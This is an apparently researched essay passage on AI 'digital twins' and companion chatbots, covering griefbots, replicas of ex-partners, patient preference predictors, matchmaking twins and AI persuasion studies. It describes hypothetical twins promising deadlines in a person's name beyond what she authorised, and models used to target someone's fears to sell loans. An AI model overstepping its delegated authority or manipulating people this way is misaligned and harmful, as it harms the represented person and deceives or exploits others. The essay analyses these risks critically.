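Companion chatbots have short-term benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who used a chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely after each session. Loneliness also fell in the control group, but on four of the seven days it was significantly lower among the chatbot users after their session. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews this study and later work. In one experiment, texting a randomly assigned human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI companion, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. In another study, students who used a wellness companion for six weeks reported better well-being than students who weren't given it.

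Results over a longer period look worse but are harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. Almost two-thirds of the original group did not return, and the researchers' statistical correction cannot show what those people would have answered. Participants also chose for themselves whether to have a companion, so a difficult year could have caused both the chatting and the isolation.

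### Griefbots

The evidence on griefbots is more relevant to the question, but there is much less of it. The accounts in Li and Lan's interviews were mostly favourable. A 24-year-old woman felt guilty for having thought that death might relieve her grandmother's suffering. She talked to an AI version of her grandmother and felt forgiven. She knew it wasn't real, but it helped. A 29-year-old compared her own AI grandmother to a crutch that could support her for a moment.

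Many of the interviewees were also wary of relying on the bot too much. A 20-year-old man who had recreated a friend was afraid of treating the bot as the friend and then getting hurt again. This caution often returned when the bot made a mistake, because a wrong memory reminded people that they were talking to software. A more accurate griefbot might therefore remove one of the current limits on dependence. Mistakes didn't have this effect on everyone, though. One man attributed his AI uncle's memory lapses to the real uncle's old age.

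Some users also got new stories about the person they had lost. The 29-year-old showed her AI grandmother an old photograph, and it replied with a story about a scarf on a windy day. She couldn't tell whether she had forgotten the event or the software had invented it. Because a griefbot can produce new stories about the past, it gives its user a reason to return that a box of letters doesn't.

Li and Lan recruited people on social media platforms where users discuss digital mourning and interviewed only those who had used a griefbot for at least a month. This excluded anyone who found the experience unbearable and soon stopped. The study had no comparison group and did not measure grief. Manevich and Haber summarise an earlier interview study with similar limits by Xygkou and colleagues (2023), in which bereaved people described griefbots as a temporary addition to human support, not a replacement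 for it.

The closest thing to outcome data on grief is a survey by Kawashima and colleagues, which Manevich and Haber also describe. Bereaved people who more strongly wanted to keep a digital bond with the dead person had higher levels of prolonged grief disorder about five months later. In this disorder, grief stays intense and disabling for far longer than usual. *The Sound of Grief*, an article on digitally recreated voices, estimates that it affects about 7% of grieving people. The survey did not measure whether people used a griefbot, and those whose grief was already worse may have wanted the bond more, as the picture study would suggest.

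Theory doesn't settle whether griefbots make mourning harder. *The Ethics of ‘Deathbots’* treats grief as a process in which the bereaved person is torn between the presence and the absence of the one who died, and argues that a bot can harm the user by interfering with that process. Li and Lan start from the theory of continuing bonds, which holds that a lasting inner connection with the dead is a normal part of mourning. The two views are compatible, since someone can keep a bond with her grandmother and still accept that she is dead. But it is unclear whether talking to a bot that imitates her grandmother would make that acceptance harder. To find out, researchers could randomly offer bereaved volunteers either a griefbot or another way of remembering, such as a recorded archive, and measure their grief for a year.

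### Recreating a former partner

In the spring of 2026, young people in China began making AI versions of their exes. Zhang reported the trend in *China trend of AI replicas of exes sparks debates about emotional cheating* (South China Morning Post, 2 May 2026). Users run the Ex-Partner.skill software described earlier, then add details such as trips, eating habits and old arguments. People who found the setup too technical paid others 25 to 45 yuan (about $4 to $7) to install it. One man spent a whole night on his ex-girlfriend's replica and said, when it finally appeared on WeChat, that the effort had been worth it.

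The software's developer, who goes by Xiaoman, told 凤凰网 that she first made it because she wanted to talk to her late grandmother, which links it to griefbots. She chose exes for the public version because they seemed easier to approach than the dead. But an ex may be psychologically harder to leave behind, because a former partner is still alive and the user can hope for a reconciliation. A warm conversation with the replica can strengthen that hope.

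Several users in Zhang's report said that the replica had helped them let go. One could finally say what had gone unsaid. Another realised, after chatting with the replica, that their ex had been less ideal than they remembered. A third uploaded thousands of messages and went through another breakup, which she said helped her think more rationally and gave her the strength to move on. These accounts are plausible because chat logs contain bad times as well as good ones, and a replica that reproduces both may correct a flattering memory.

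Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a woman surnamed Chen who wanted to talk to an ex-boyfriend but couldn't. In November 2025 she built an agent to imitate him on Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot app. She entered his background, personality and verbal habits and uploaded recordings of his voice. By the time the service closed the following July, she and the agent had exchanged more than 35,000 messages, roughly 140 to 150 a day.

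At first the agent gave her a way to say things she had bottled up. Then chatting with it became an addiction and made her cling to the past. The agent also became less like the man it was based on. It was always available and more attentive than he had been, and she began to value it more than her real memories of the two of them. Her case includes most of the steps described above, including the attachment from before the first message. However, it is one person's account, given to a news outlet after the loss, and it leaves out how much contact with other people she gave up.

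It isn't clear how Chen differs from the users who felt closure. Those users may have stopped sooner, wanted something different, or posted about their experience while it was still new. The same person could even feel better after a week and be unable to stop after eight months. No published study appears to have followed users of these replicas, so nobody knows how common either outcome is.

### Comparisons with therapy

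Supporters of such replicas can point to the empty-chair technique, an established exercise from Gestalt therapy. The client faces an empty chair, imagines an absent person sitting in it and says what they never managed to say. Often the client then switches seats and answers as the other person. Therapists use the exercise for unfinished business such as guilt or anger towards someone who has died or left. Nadia could use Tom's twin in much the same way, and the woman who felt forgiven by her AI grandmother arguably did.

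The exercise and the twin differ most in where the other person's answer comes from. In the second chair, the client has to work out what the other person might have felt, and this effort is part of the treatment, but a twin supplies the answer. If it apologises, Nadia hasn't had to imagine Tom's side of the story, and she may treat the apology as evidence about him. The exercise also takes place with a therapist who can slow it down or stop it, and it ends with the appointment, whereas Nadia can open the twin again on the way home.

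Manevich and Haber compare griefbots to what therapists call transitional objects, such as a blanket that helps a small child cope when a parent is away. They think a griefbot might help a mourner in a similar way, but note that, unlike a blanket, it responds and produces new content. Practitioners have raised concerns about attachment and safety. Wanqiu, a marriage consultant whom Zhang interviewed, thought couples could use a digital ex to reflect on past problems, but warned that it could foster an attachment that keeps people from forming healthy relationships. Clinicians in a study by Yockel and colleagues, which Manevich and Haber cite, had strong reservations about giving AI tools to children who expect to lose a parent, and stressed the need for professional oversight.

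These are reasons to expect a twin to work differently from an empty chair, and no trial has compared the two. A therapist could remove some of the differences by using a twin only during sessions, challenging its answers and deleting it at the end of treatment, but the invented answers would still be a problem.

People may also be able to get help from a chatbot without recreating anyone. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) tested a chatbot that helps users reconsider their beliefs about a breakup. They randomly assigned 254 US and UK adults who had been through a breakup to either one chatbot session or a survey alone. Seven days later, distress had fallen about five points more in the chatbot group on a standard breakup scale, and the effect was fairly large (0.70 standard deviations) among people who completed the study. A smaller advantage seemed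 to persist after a month. The comparison group had no conversation, so some of the benefit may have come from attention or from expecting to feel better. But a single session gave people little opportunity to become dependent, and there is no comparable evidence that a replica of an ex helps.

### When the service changes or ends

Many users in China lost their AI companions in the summer of 2026, when new rules banned services from inducing emotional dependence. Doubao and Qwen, a chatbot from Alibaba, withdrew their companion features on 15 July, the day the rules took effect. The Next Web's *Doubao's AI companions are gone* adds that Tencent had removed user-built agents from its Yuanbao app on 30 June and that NetEase Cloud Music had closed its Miaoshi app on 14 July. Qwen's companions disappeared at once, while Doubao gave users until 15 October to move their characters to a sister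 app, Maoxiang, before permanent deletion. In 2024 Doubao's users had already created more than eight million agents, but no published figure shows how many imitated real people.

One 24-year-old student told Sixth Tone that losing her companion, a video game character she had chatted with for more than five hours a day, felt like a breakup. Other users tried to revive their partners by uploading old chats to different apps, according to Fortune's *'I still miss him'* (2026). Chen moved her data to Maoxiang, joined a group that campaigned for users' rights, and paid for a new agent of her ex on another platform, but it never felt the same.

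Moving a twin to another provider may disappoint the user because an exported chat log contains only the data, not the LLM or the software that selects memories. The new provider's model will turn the same data into a somewhat different person. Someone with an invented companion gets an unfamiliar character, whereas Chen got a worse likeness of a man she had already lost. A widow whose griefbot shuts down may feel that her husband has died again.

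An update can have a similar effect even if the service stays open. In *‘Cyber heartbreak’ wave sweeps China social media as users grieve ‘loss’*, Yang describes users who mourned AI partners that had become colder after upgrades. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) interviewed 16 young adults about their relationships with AI companions. After each update, one participant wondered whether her companion was still himself or another model that had inherited his memories. A twin's user may wonder whether the person it models would really have spoken to them the way it now does, which is a more painful question.

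Losing access doesn't affect everyone so badly, and some people stop using an AI companion without difficulty. One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* had started seeing one after a breakup with a human partner and gradually stopped as she healed. Another no longer needed hers once her exams were over. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) argues that the effects of a disruption probably depend on how it happens, which would make the provider's handling of it important.

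In the UK trial, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the model when the month ended, although it took extra time. Of those who did, 15.8% felt worse afterwards with the coldest of the five models, compared with 2% to 3.5% with the other four. Offering a farewell therefore seems fairly safe after a month with an unfamiliar chatbot, but saying goodbye to a twin of one's mother could be much harder.

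Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that platforms should give users ways to mourn, save their memories and move their characters elsewhere. These aims can conflict for a dependent user. A saved archive would preserve the other Chen's messages to her ex's replica and let the conversation end, while a working copy would let it continue. She says the original replica was keeping her from moving on, but she has already paid for a copy on another platform and says she would willingly pay if Doubao brought its feature back.

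## When the twin is taken for the person

Chen built the copy of her ex-boyfriend herself, so she knew he wasn't the one answering. Other people who deal with a twin may be less clear about this, and they can make mistakes even if they aren't fond of it. A therapist may believe a model's account of a patient over the patient's own. A client may plan around a promise that a twin made in someone's name, thinking the person made it.

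### When a patient disagrees with his twin

Bonagiri and colleagues use the term "epistemic authority shift" for the point when people trust a twin's account of someone over that person's own. Their example is Diego, the invented patient whose clinic tries out treatments on a model of him. His care team might use it to test whether a direct message about avoidance would motivate him or make him more ashamed.

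Suppose the model predicts that involving Diego's family would help, and that he will resist the idea because he avoids difficult situations. Diego then tells his therapist that involving them would do harm. The therapist could treat his objection as a reason to doubt the model, but because the model predicted it, the therapist may instead read it as a symptom and trust the model more.

The objection confirms only that Diego objects, not that his family would help. Some invented numbers show what it ought to count for. Say the model puts the chance that family involvement would help at 0.6. Among patients whom it would help, 30% object anyway, perhaps out of shame. Among patients whom it would harm, 80% object. Bayes' rule then gives:

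P(helps | objects) = (0.6 × 0.3) ÷ (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.18 ÷ 0.50 = 0.36

After hearing Diego, the therapist should think that family involvement probably wouldn't help.

Diego's objection would carry no information if patients objected equally often whether the treatment helped or harmed. That can happen, since a severely depressed person may say that nothing will work. So a therapist can have a good reason to discount an objection, but that reason has to come from evidence about how often such patients turn out to be right. A therapist who would count both agreement and disagreement in the model's favour isn't testing it, because they can't both support it. If Diego's objection makes it more likely that his family would help, his agreement would have to make it less likely.

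People can also give up authority over their own feelings, as some of the smartwatch users described earlier did. Bonagiri and colleagues expect something similar when a twin repeatedly predicts burnout, relapse or rejection. The user may mistake an ordinary bad week for the start of a relapse, or avoid whatever the twin marks as risky. They compare such a twin to a notebook that has become part of how its owner thinks, and argue that the twin's failures could therefore do more damage than one bad recommendation from an ordinary tool.

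The clinic has a reasonable case for using the model. Trying treatments on a simulation is safer than trying them on Diego, and his own account of his family could be wrong. But the simulation can replace a conversation with him. Bonagiri and colleagues point out that institutions may prefer simulation because real participation is slower, costs more and meets more resistance. For example, an employer could simulate whether a worker would resign, without asking her what was bothering her.

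### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Diego's twin can also help make its own predictions come true. In another of Bonagiri and colleagues' examples, the twin predicts that Diego will disengage from therapy. His clinicians become careful around him, he trusts them less, and he disengages. This is a case of performative prediction, in which a prediction influences the outcome it predicts.

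Suppose a clinic has 100 patients like Diego, 20 of whom would drop out under its usual care. Its model forecasts a dropout rate of 40%. The therapists respond by becoming cautious, avoiding painful subjects and setting fewer exercises. Patients feel they aren't making progress, and 35 of them leave. The forecast was 20 points too high for usual care, and the therapists' reaction to it caused 15 additional dropouts. But an evaluator who compares the 40% forecast with the 35% result will conclude that the model was nearly right.

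The table adds a clinic that responds to the same forecast in a more useful way.

| What the therapists do with the 40% forecast | Patients who drop out | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|
| They never see it | 20% | 20 points |
| They see it and become cautious | 35% | 5 points |
| They see it and phone everyone who misses a session | 10% | 30 points |

The model looks more accurate where it does harm than where it helps, so a provider that selects models by their accuracy in use could keep the more harmful one.

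Retraining may not correct the error. Suppose the therapists become cautious whenever the forecast is above 30%. The clinic retrains the model on its latest results, and the new forecast is 35%. The therapists stay cautious, 35% of patients leave again, and the forecast is exactly right. A forecast of 20% would also have been right, because the therapists would have carried on as usual and 20% of patients would have left. The clinic can't tell from accuracy alone that the higher forecast causes 15 more patients in every hundred to leave.

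The clinic could detect the effect by hiding the forecast from a randomly chosen half of its therapists and comparing the two groups' patient dropout rates. Running the model in the "shadow mode" described earlier would expose the original 20-point error but wouldn't show how therapists behave once they see the forecasts, so the clinic would probably need both tests.

### Couples who consult models of each other

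A couple can set off the same process outside a trial. Suppose Ana wants to talk to Ben about money and first asks a model of him how he will take it. The model predicts that he will be defensive, so she puts it off for a week and then reads him a prepared speech. Ben would have been fine with a casual question, but now he wonders what she has been keeping from him, and he gets defensive.

If Ana drops the subject instead, the forecast is never tested. Suppose the model predicts that conversations with Ben about ten subjects will go badly. Ana raises two of them anyway, and both conversations go badly. Every forecast she tested was correct, even if Ben would happily have discussed the other eight subjects.

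Ben may be consulting a model of Ana at the same time. It could interpret her week of silence as coldness and advise him to give her space. His distance would then look to Ana like the defensiveness her model of him had predicted. Each would be reacting to a forecast about the other without knowing it.

The same shift in authority could happen here. Suppose Ben says he isn't angry, just tired. Ana checks the app, which puts the chance of anger at 70%, and decides he is in denial. A therapist with many patients may notice that the model often gets such cases wrong, but Ana can learn this only from Ben, whom she no longer believes.

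The risk depends largely on how the couple use the output. The messaging assistant that one couple designed with Naito and colleagues would prompt each partner to consider the other's perspective, but they would still have to find out what that perspective was. A model that suggested a question for Ana to ask Ben would carry less risk than one that supplied his answer. She could also tell him about the forecast, which might annoy him but would at least let her hear his side.

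### Predicting what an incapacitated patient would want

Ben and Diego can at least object to what a model predicts about them. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, propose using a model for patients who can't. They begin with the case of S, a 26-year-old married woman whose heart stops one morning. Doctors resuscitate her, but the lack of oxygen has severely injured her brain, and six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state. Her family has to decide whether to keep feeding her by tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

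In many countries, relatives in this position are supposed to use substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that this combines a factual question, what the patient would have decided if she could, with the moral claim that her relatives should decide the same way. According to Earp and colleagues, when it is unclear which treatment is medically best, relatives do only slightly better than chance at identifying the patient's wishes. Many also find the responsibility very distressing.

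*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes an earlier attempt to help them, proposed by Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. Their Patient Preference Predictor would use large surveys to link people's treatment preferences to characteristics such as age, education and religion. It might show, for instance, that most young women like S would refuse tube feeding. Critics replied that even an accurate prediction would fail to respect her. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* summarises their objection that a medical decision should reflect the patient's own values rather than correlations across a population.

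Earp and colleagues try to meet this objection with a personalised predictor, which they call P4. Developers would further train an LLM on the patient's emails, social media posts, health records and recorded conversations with doctors. People could also answer questions about imagined illnesses while they were well, or play games that force them to trade one value against another. Developers could give medical material more weight by training the model on it more often than on, say, a shopping history. The predictor would then estimate which treatment the patient would choose, how she would want others to make the decision, and how strongly she held these preferences. It might predict that S would want tube feeding to continue even though most similar women wouldn't.

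This answers the objection only if the model uses what is personal about S. If it relied on stereotypes, as the mega-study's twins did, her family would get the older kind of prediction under her name.

The proposal drew fifteen responses in one bioethics journal and a long critique in another. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to the published critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. Several critics had doubted that an LLM could be accurate enough for a hospital. Two of them, Starke and Jox, have since helped to build a prototype that uses somewhat different methods. It was up to 70.6% accurate, which its developers consider at least as good as typical estimates for human surrogates. Earp and colleagues also cite an accuracy of about 85% for models built from interviews. That figure appears to be the normalised score of Park and colleagues'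 agents, which is higher than their raw agreement with people, so it overstates how often a prediction about S would be right.

Another critic, Sharadin, observes that LLMs often respond to irrelevant features of a question, such as how polite it is. Two doctors who worded the question differently might therefore get different answers about S. Earp and colleagues accept that this needs systematic testing and suggest methods such as combining the results of many wordings. They add that framing sways people too. The comparison is fair, but a single output from a model may not show uncertainty the way a wavering relative might.

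The objection that nobody can check the prediction is harder to answer. If the doctors stop feeding S and she dies, no evidence that she wanted to live can come to light. Even a patient who recovers may have changed so much that her later opinion doesn't settle what she would have said before. Earp and colleagues reply that every method has this problem, including asking her husband. They propose asking people who can still answer what they would choose in imagined medical situations, and seeing whether relatives or the model predict those choices better. Where possible, researchers could also study people who are close to losing capacity. This is probably the best test available, but what people say about an imagined illness may differ from what they would want once they had it.

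Starke and Jox also argue that respecting a patient means grasping her reasons, and that grasping them takes experience of her life and relationships. In reply, Earp and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "understand". A system might follow a person's reasoning without being conscious, but if understanding requires a subjective grasp of how things fit together, the predictor is unlikely to have it. They also note that people don't always reach their preferences by reasoning. For the family, being able to examine the grounds for a prediction may matter more than whether the predictor understands. An email in which S described an uncle's last months would give her husband and parents something to discuss, while a bare probability would mostly help one side win the argument.

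Some patients also care about how others decide for them. S might have preferred to leave the choice to her husband even if he was likely to get it wrong. The personalised predictor is supposed to estimate such wishes too, but this is circular, because her family would be relying on the model to find out whether she would have wanted them to rely on it. Under the 2024 proposal, the patient would ideally give permission in advance, but a surrogate could otherwise give it, so the problem could arise often.

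Critics also worry about privacy, cost and harm to family relationships. They question whether social media posts show what a person really values, since people write them for an audience. Earp and colleagues conclude that such objections call for careful design and regulation, not for abandoning the idea. That seems reasonable if the predictor supplies evidence that relatives weigh against their own knowledge of her. It is less convincing if a hospital uses the output to settle a dispute, when the temptation to rely on it would be greatest. Annoni and colleagues include this proposal among those whose "twin" language implies more than current systems can deliver. S's parents might well defer to a "digital psychological twin" when they would question a statistical estimate.

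The most promising version comes from two commentators, Ballantyne and Style, who suggest using the predictor to draft an advance directive while the person can still read and correct it. If S had done this at 25, she could have crossed out a wrong answer about tube feeding. She would also have thought about the question, and we can't tell from her emails alone whether she ever did. Few people write advance directives now, and having a draft to correct might persuade more people to write one.

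### When a twin speaks in someone's name

Annoni and colleagues note that two children can have the same bicycle, meaning two bicycles that are alike, or the same mother, meaning one person. At best, a twin is the same as the person it models in the way that the bicycles are the same. This matters most when the twin makes promises. If the twin of Maya, the invented designer, writes "You'll have it by Friday" to a client, Maya hasn't promised anything, even though those may be exactly the words she would have used.

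A twin takes a proxy action when it sends a message, makes a promise or makes a decision in someone's name. Bonagiri and colleagues identify four gaps that proxy actions can create, and all four can appear in that one email.

The source gap is the client's uncertainty about who wrote the message. Maya may have typed it, the twin may have sent it alone, or she may have approved a draft by the twin. These would be three different acts. If she approved the draft, she made the commitment herself, but a message labelled as coming from her twin might be closer to a provisional offer from an assistant.

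The authorisation gap is the difference between what Maya permitted and what she would have agreed to in this case. She allowed the twin to handle scheduling, and setting a delivery date is arguably scheduling. But she would have noticed that Friday meant working through her daughter's birthday. Broad permissions make the twin useful, but they also allow it to make this mistake.

The interpretation gap arises when people treat the twin's tone or judgement as Maya's. Maya would have told the client directly that the brief was a mess. The twin softened this to "a few small questions", so the client concludes that she is happy with it. If this keeps happening, colleagues may come to see Maya as accommodating and start asking more of her. Her later emails, written under that pressure, then give the twin further evidence that she is accommodating. In this way, the interpretation gap can lead to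 a performative prediction.

The liability gap appears when the work isn't done by Friday. The provider says the twin learned from Maya's data, her employer says the message came from her account, and Maya says she never agreed. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that she could end up in a "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled.

Labels and logs would help with some of this, but a label mainly helps people recognize that they are dealing with the twin rather than the person. For example, the employees who consult the AI double of Circle's chief executive know what they are talking to, but they could still act on an answer he wouldn't have given.

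These problems can be avoided without banning delegation, and Bonagiri and colleagues don't propose a ban. Maya's clients like getting quick answers, and people have long let assistants write on their behalf. But unlike an assistant that books her flights, a twin sounds like Maya and reasons from her documents. Closer imitation makes the twin more useful, but it also makes people more likely to mistake its output for her own decision.

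The source gap can also spoil messages that Maya writes herself. Suppose she spends an hour on a condolence letter to her friend Lena, whose father has died. If Lena knows that a twin handles much of Maya's correspondence, she may wonder whether Maya wrote this letter, and nothing in its wording can reassure her. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, advice was just as influential when people thought it came from an AI. But part of a condolence letter's value lies in the trouble the writer took, so learning that a twin wrote it could hurt Lena even if she had found every sentence comforting.

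### Twins that meet before their owners do

Maya's client will eventually speak to Maya, but a twin can also determine whether two people meet. *Cognibit* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where users' digital twins talk to one another to estimate whether the users would get on. In the published procedure, the software starts with 200 people and shows the user five.

It begins by scoring every candidate without any conversation:

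first score = 0.60 × similar personality + 0.25 × shared interests + 0.10 × diversity + 0.05 × richness of profile

The top 20 go through to a simulated conversation of three turns between the two twins. The software rates how well it went and combines the results:

final score = 0.7 × first score + 0.3 × conversation score

Suppose one candidate has a first score of 0.80, but his twin comes across badly in conversation with the user's twin and gets 0.20 for it. His final score is 0.62. Another candidate has a first score of 0.65, but her twin comes across well and gets 0.90, which raises her final score to 0.73. If only one of the five places is left, she gets it.

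Under this design, the user never sees the other 195 people. The formula removes 180 of them, and another 15 drop out after a short exchange between two pieces of software. A man with a dry sense of humour may be dropped because his twin joked without his warmth. Neither he nor the woman who might have liked him will know that it happened. Such mistakes are very hard to discover, for the same reason that Ana never learns about the eight subjects she avoided.

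The benefits are uncertain. Ye and colleagues ran the procedure for 30 target users on candidate profiles from a research dataset, and had a separate LLM rate the recommended pairs from 1 to 5. Random recommendations averaged 2.21, the first formula alone 2.82, and the full procedure 3.08. So the twins' conversations added 0.26 points and took more than five minutes of computing per user. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the gain would carry over to real meetings.

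They also analyse a 14-day pilot of an earlier version with 20 people. Eight of them initiated 18 in-person meetings between them, six of which went badly. The pilot had no comparison group, three-quarters of the participants came from anxiety support groups, and a location-based game also brought people together, so the results can't show whether twins choose better or worse than people do. Some participants pursued matches that the software had scored poorly, and occasionally the software turned out to be wrong. Users can override a low score in this way only for candidates they know about.

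Participants trusted the system more when they could read their twins' conversations and see how it had calculated the scores. But each conversation also includes another person's twin. If a woman's twin draws on her private messages, a man who reads the transcript could arrive at their first date knowing that she is afraid of being left. People usually choose when to tell someone such things, and often wait until the other person has shared something similar. The twin may also have made the fear up, and she couldn't correct his false belief because she wouldn't know he held it.

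### A mother and her twin

A user can also keep the twin and the person separate and take advantage of the difference. Sarah Baldeo, a cognitive neuroscientist who spent much of a year travelling for work, built a chatbot version of herself for her 15-year-old son. *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself* (Landymore, 2026) retells the story from her interview with Business Insider. Baldeo uploaded screenshots of their text messages, along with documents about her values and the family's rules, and encouraged him to ask the chatbot for advice.

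A son asked an AI clone of his mother how to convince his real mother to let him hang out at a coffee shop in Chicago. The clone's reply began, "Your mom very much values new experiences." Tech Times UK's *Mom's AI Clone Was Used Against Her* (2026), which relies on the same interview as this account, adds that he used the advice to persuade her.

The boy treated his mother's twin as a source of information about her, and it answered in that role, referring to her as "your mom". He knew he still needed permission from his mother herself. He didn't argue with the twin or trick it, although some of the coverage presents this as a boy outsmarting it.

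At first, Baldeo felt "manipulated by my own reasoning", though she later decided that her son had used the chatbot cleverly. Her first reaction may overstate how well the twin reproduced her reasoning. Landymore found its reply full of platitudes, and a chatbot that knew nothing about her could have guessed that a parent would like to hear about new experiences. Her son had not confused the twin with her, but Baldeo took its reasoning for her own.

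## Manipulation and twins made without consent

A shadow twin is a twin that someone builds without the represented person's knowledge or meaningful consent. The chatbot that Baldeo's son consulted was not one, because Baldeo built it herself and chose what went into it. Bonagiri and colleagues discuss shadow twins together with manipulation because they think a main reason for building one is to influence the person it models. That may be why an advertiser or a political campaign would want one. Nadia built her shadow twin of Tom because she missed him, but she could still use it to work out how to win him back.

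### What a shadow twin is made from

Most of the data needed to make a twin without someone's consent already exists. Bonagiri and colleagues list platform logs, workplace monitoring, school and medical records, purchased data and information supplied by other people. Suppose Diego's employer wants to know whether he is about to resign. It already has his emails, calendar and login times. If a manager gives these to an LLM and asks how Diego would react to being refused a pay rise, the company has a rough model of him, even though nobody set out to build a twin. The manager can also keep asking how Diego would react to new situations, which isn't possible with a list of his purchases.

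Relatives and former partners usually hold less data about a person than a company does, but it is more intimate. They can also add to it from memory. According to Gamereactor's *An AI tool allows users to recreate their exes*, the software accepts the user's own recollections. A user with few messages can therefore build much of the twin from their own account of the relationship, including anything they have misremembered.

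Some shadow models are by-products of a twin that its owner agreed to. The Digital Me keeps an entry on each of its owner's contacts. Martin, the fictional technology enthusiast, may have consented to everything, but his friend Peter hasn't. If Martin asks the system how Peter would respond to a request for money, the entry on Peter functions as a small shadow twin.

### The same prediction in different hands

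A therapist might use a model of Diego to learn which remarks would shame him and avoid them. Someone who wants to shame him could use the same output to do so. Bonagiri and colleagues therefore treat dual use, where one capability serves both helpful and harmful ends, as normal for these systems. An insurer could use a clinic's model to guess whether Diego will stick to his treatment, and an employer could use one to guess whether he is interested in joining a union.

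Accuracy matters to both sides, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a message can touch on one of four fears, and Diego is vulnerable to one of them. A therapist who picks one at random will touch on his 25% of the time. If a model identifies his fear correctly 80% of the time, she can avoid the one it names and pick at random from the other three, and she will touch on his about 7% of the time.

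Suppose a company that sells expensive loans gets the same model, and that a message aimed at the right fear persuades Diego 30% of the time, one aimed at the wrong fear 5%, and a general sales pitch 12%. With the model that is right 80% of the time, the company succeeds 25% of the time, about twice as often as with the general pitch. With a model that is right only a quarter of the time, it succeeds 11% of the time, which is worse than the general pitch, so a model too inaccurate to help Diego's therapist wouldn't help the lender either.

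Some evidence supports the assumption that a wrong guess about the reader is less persuasive than no guess. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared charity appeals that an LLM had tailored to the reader, appeals tailored to the wrong sort of reader, and generic ones. The wrongly tailored appeals consistently did worst. Correctly tailored appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of the two studies.

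Twins can also predict, to a modest degree, which messages a person will like. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used data from 301 young adult smokers who were trying to quit or planned to. Each had rated ten messages about quitting. The researchers gave an LLM the person's profile and seven of the ratings, then had it predict the other three. On a five-point scale, the best twins predicted the exact rating 45% to 49% of the time, depending on the question, while LLMs without the person's earlier ratings reached 39% at most. When ratings were grouped as positive, neutral or negative, the twins were right 66% to 75% of the time.

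The participants' ratings don't show whether any message helped them stop smoking. This use was benign, but a lender could run the same procedure on a customer's past responses to its advertisements.

Rehearsing on a twin can also mislead the person doing it. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* reports that when researchers asked people and their twins to consider the other side of an issue, the twins changed their attitudes less than the people did, although the two groups received slightly different wording. The twins also reacted less than the people to imagined conflict and time pressure, and more to imagined pain. A seller who tested pitches on such a twin might drop a pitch that would have worked on the real person.

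For an abuser, the gain in accuracy may be small. A controlling husband who has lived with his wife for ten years already knows what frightens her. A model of her could still give him more drafts to choose from than he would have the patience to write. It could also give the same knowledge to someone who has never met her.

### How persuasive AI is without a model of the person

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of AI persuasion against skilled humans. The June preprint, since extended, is from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and two other universities, and reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, each person stated how far they agreed with a UK policy, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then answered again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters,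 four of them world champions. The debaters had helped to choose the issues and could win up to £1,000.

The debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the last experiment, professional canvassers and an AI asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

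The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produced. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very poor at telling when their partner had made things up.

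Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the participants who answered again. Its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The participants were also talking to strangers about public questions, usually for less than 15 minutes. Still, conversations full of facts can persuade people without any model of the individual, so a twin would have to improve on an already effective persuader.

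### How much personal information adds

On political questions, personalisation seems to add very little to persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 LLMs on 76,977 people and tried three kinds of personalisation. It put the person's starting opinion and reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations that included such information, and used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence made it about 2.3 points more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

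*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) gives a much larger figure, citing a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues for the claim that personalisation raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. If half of all people would otherwise have been persuaded, that increase would raise the share to 64%. But *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) describes what appears to be the same experiment as a contest between a personalised GPT-4 and a human opponent. If so, the 81.2% combines the effect of personalisation with the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a human, and we can't tell from it how much the personal information contributed.

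Few experiments separate the effect of personalisation from the general persuasiveness of language models. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed had explicitly used personalisation.

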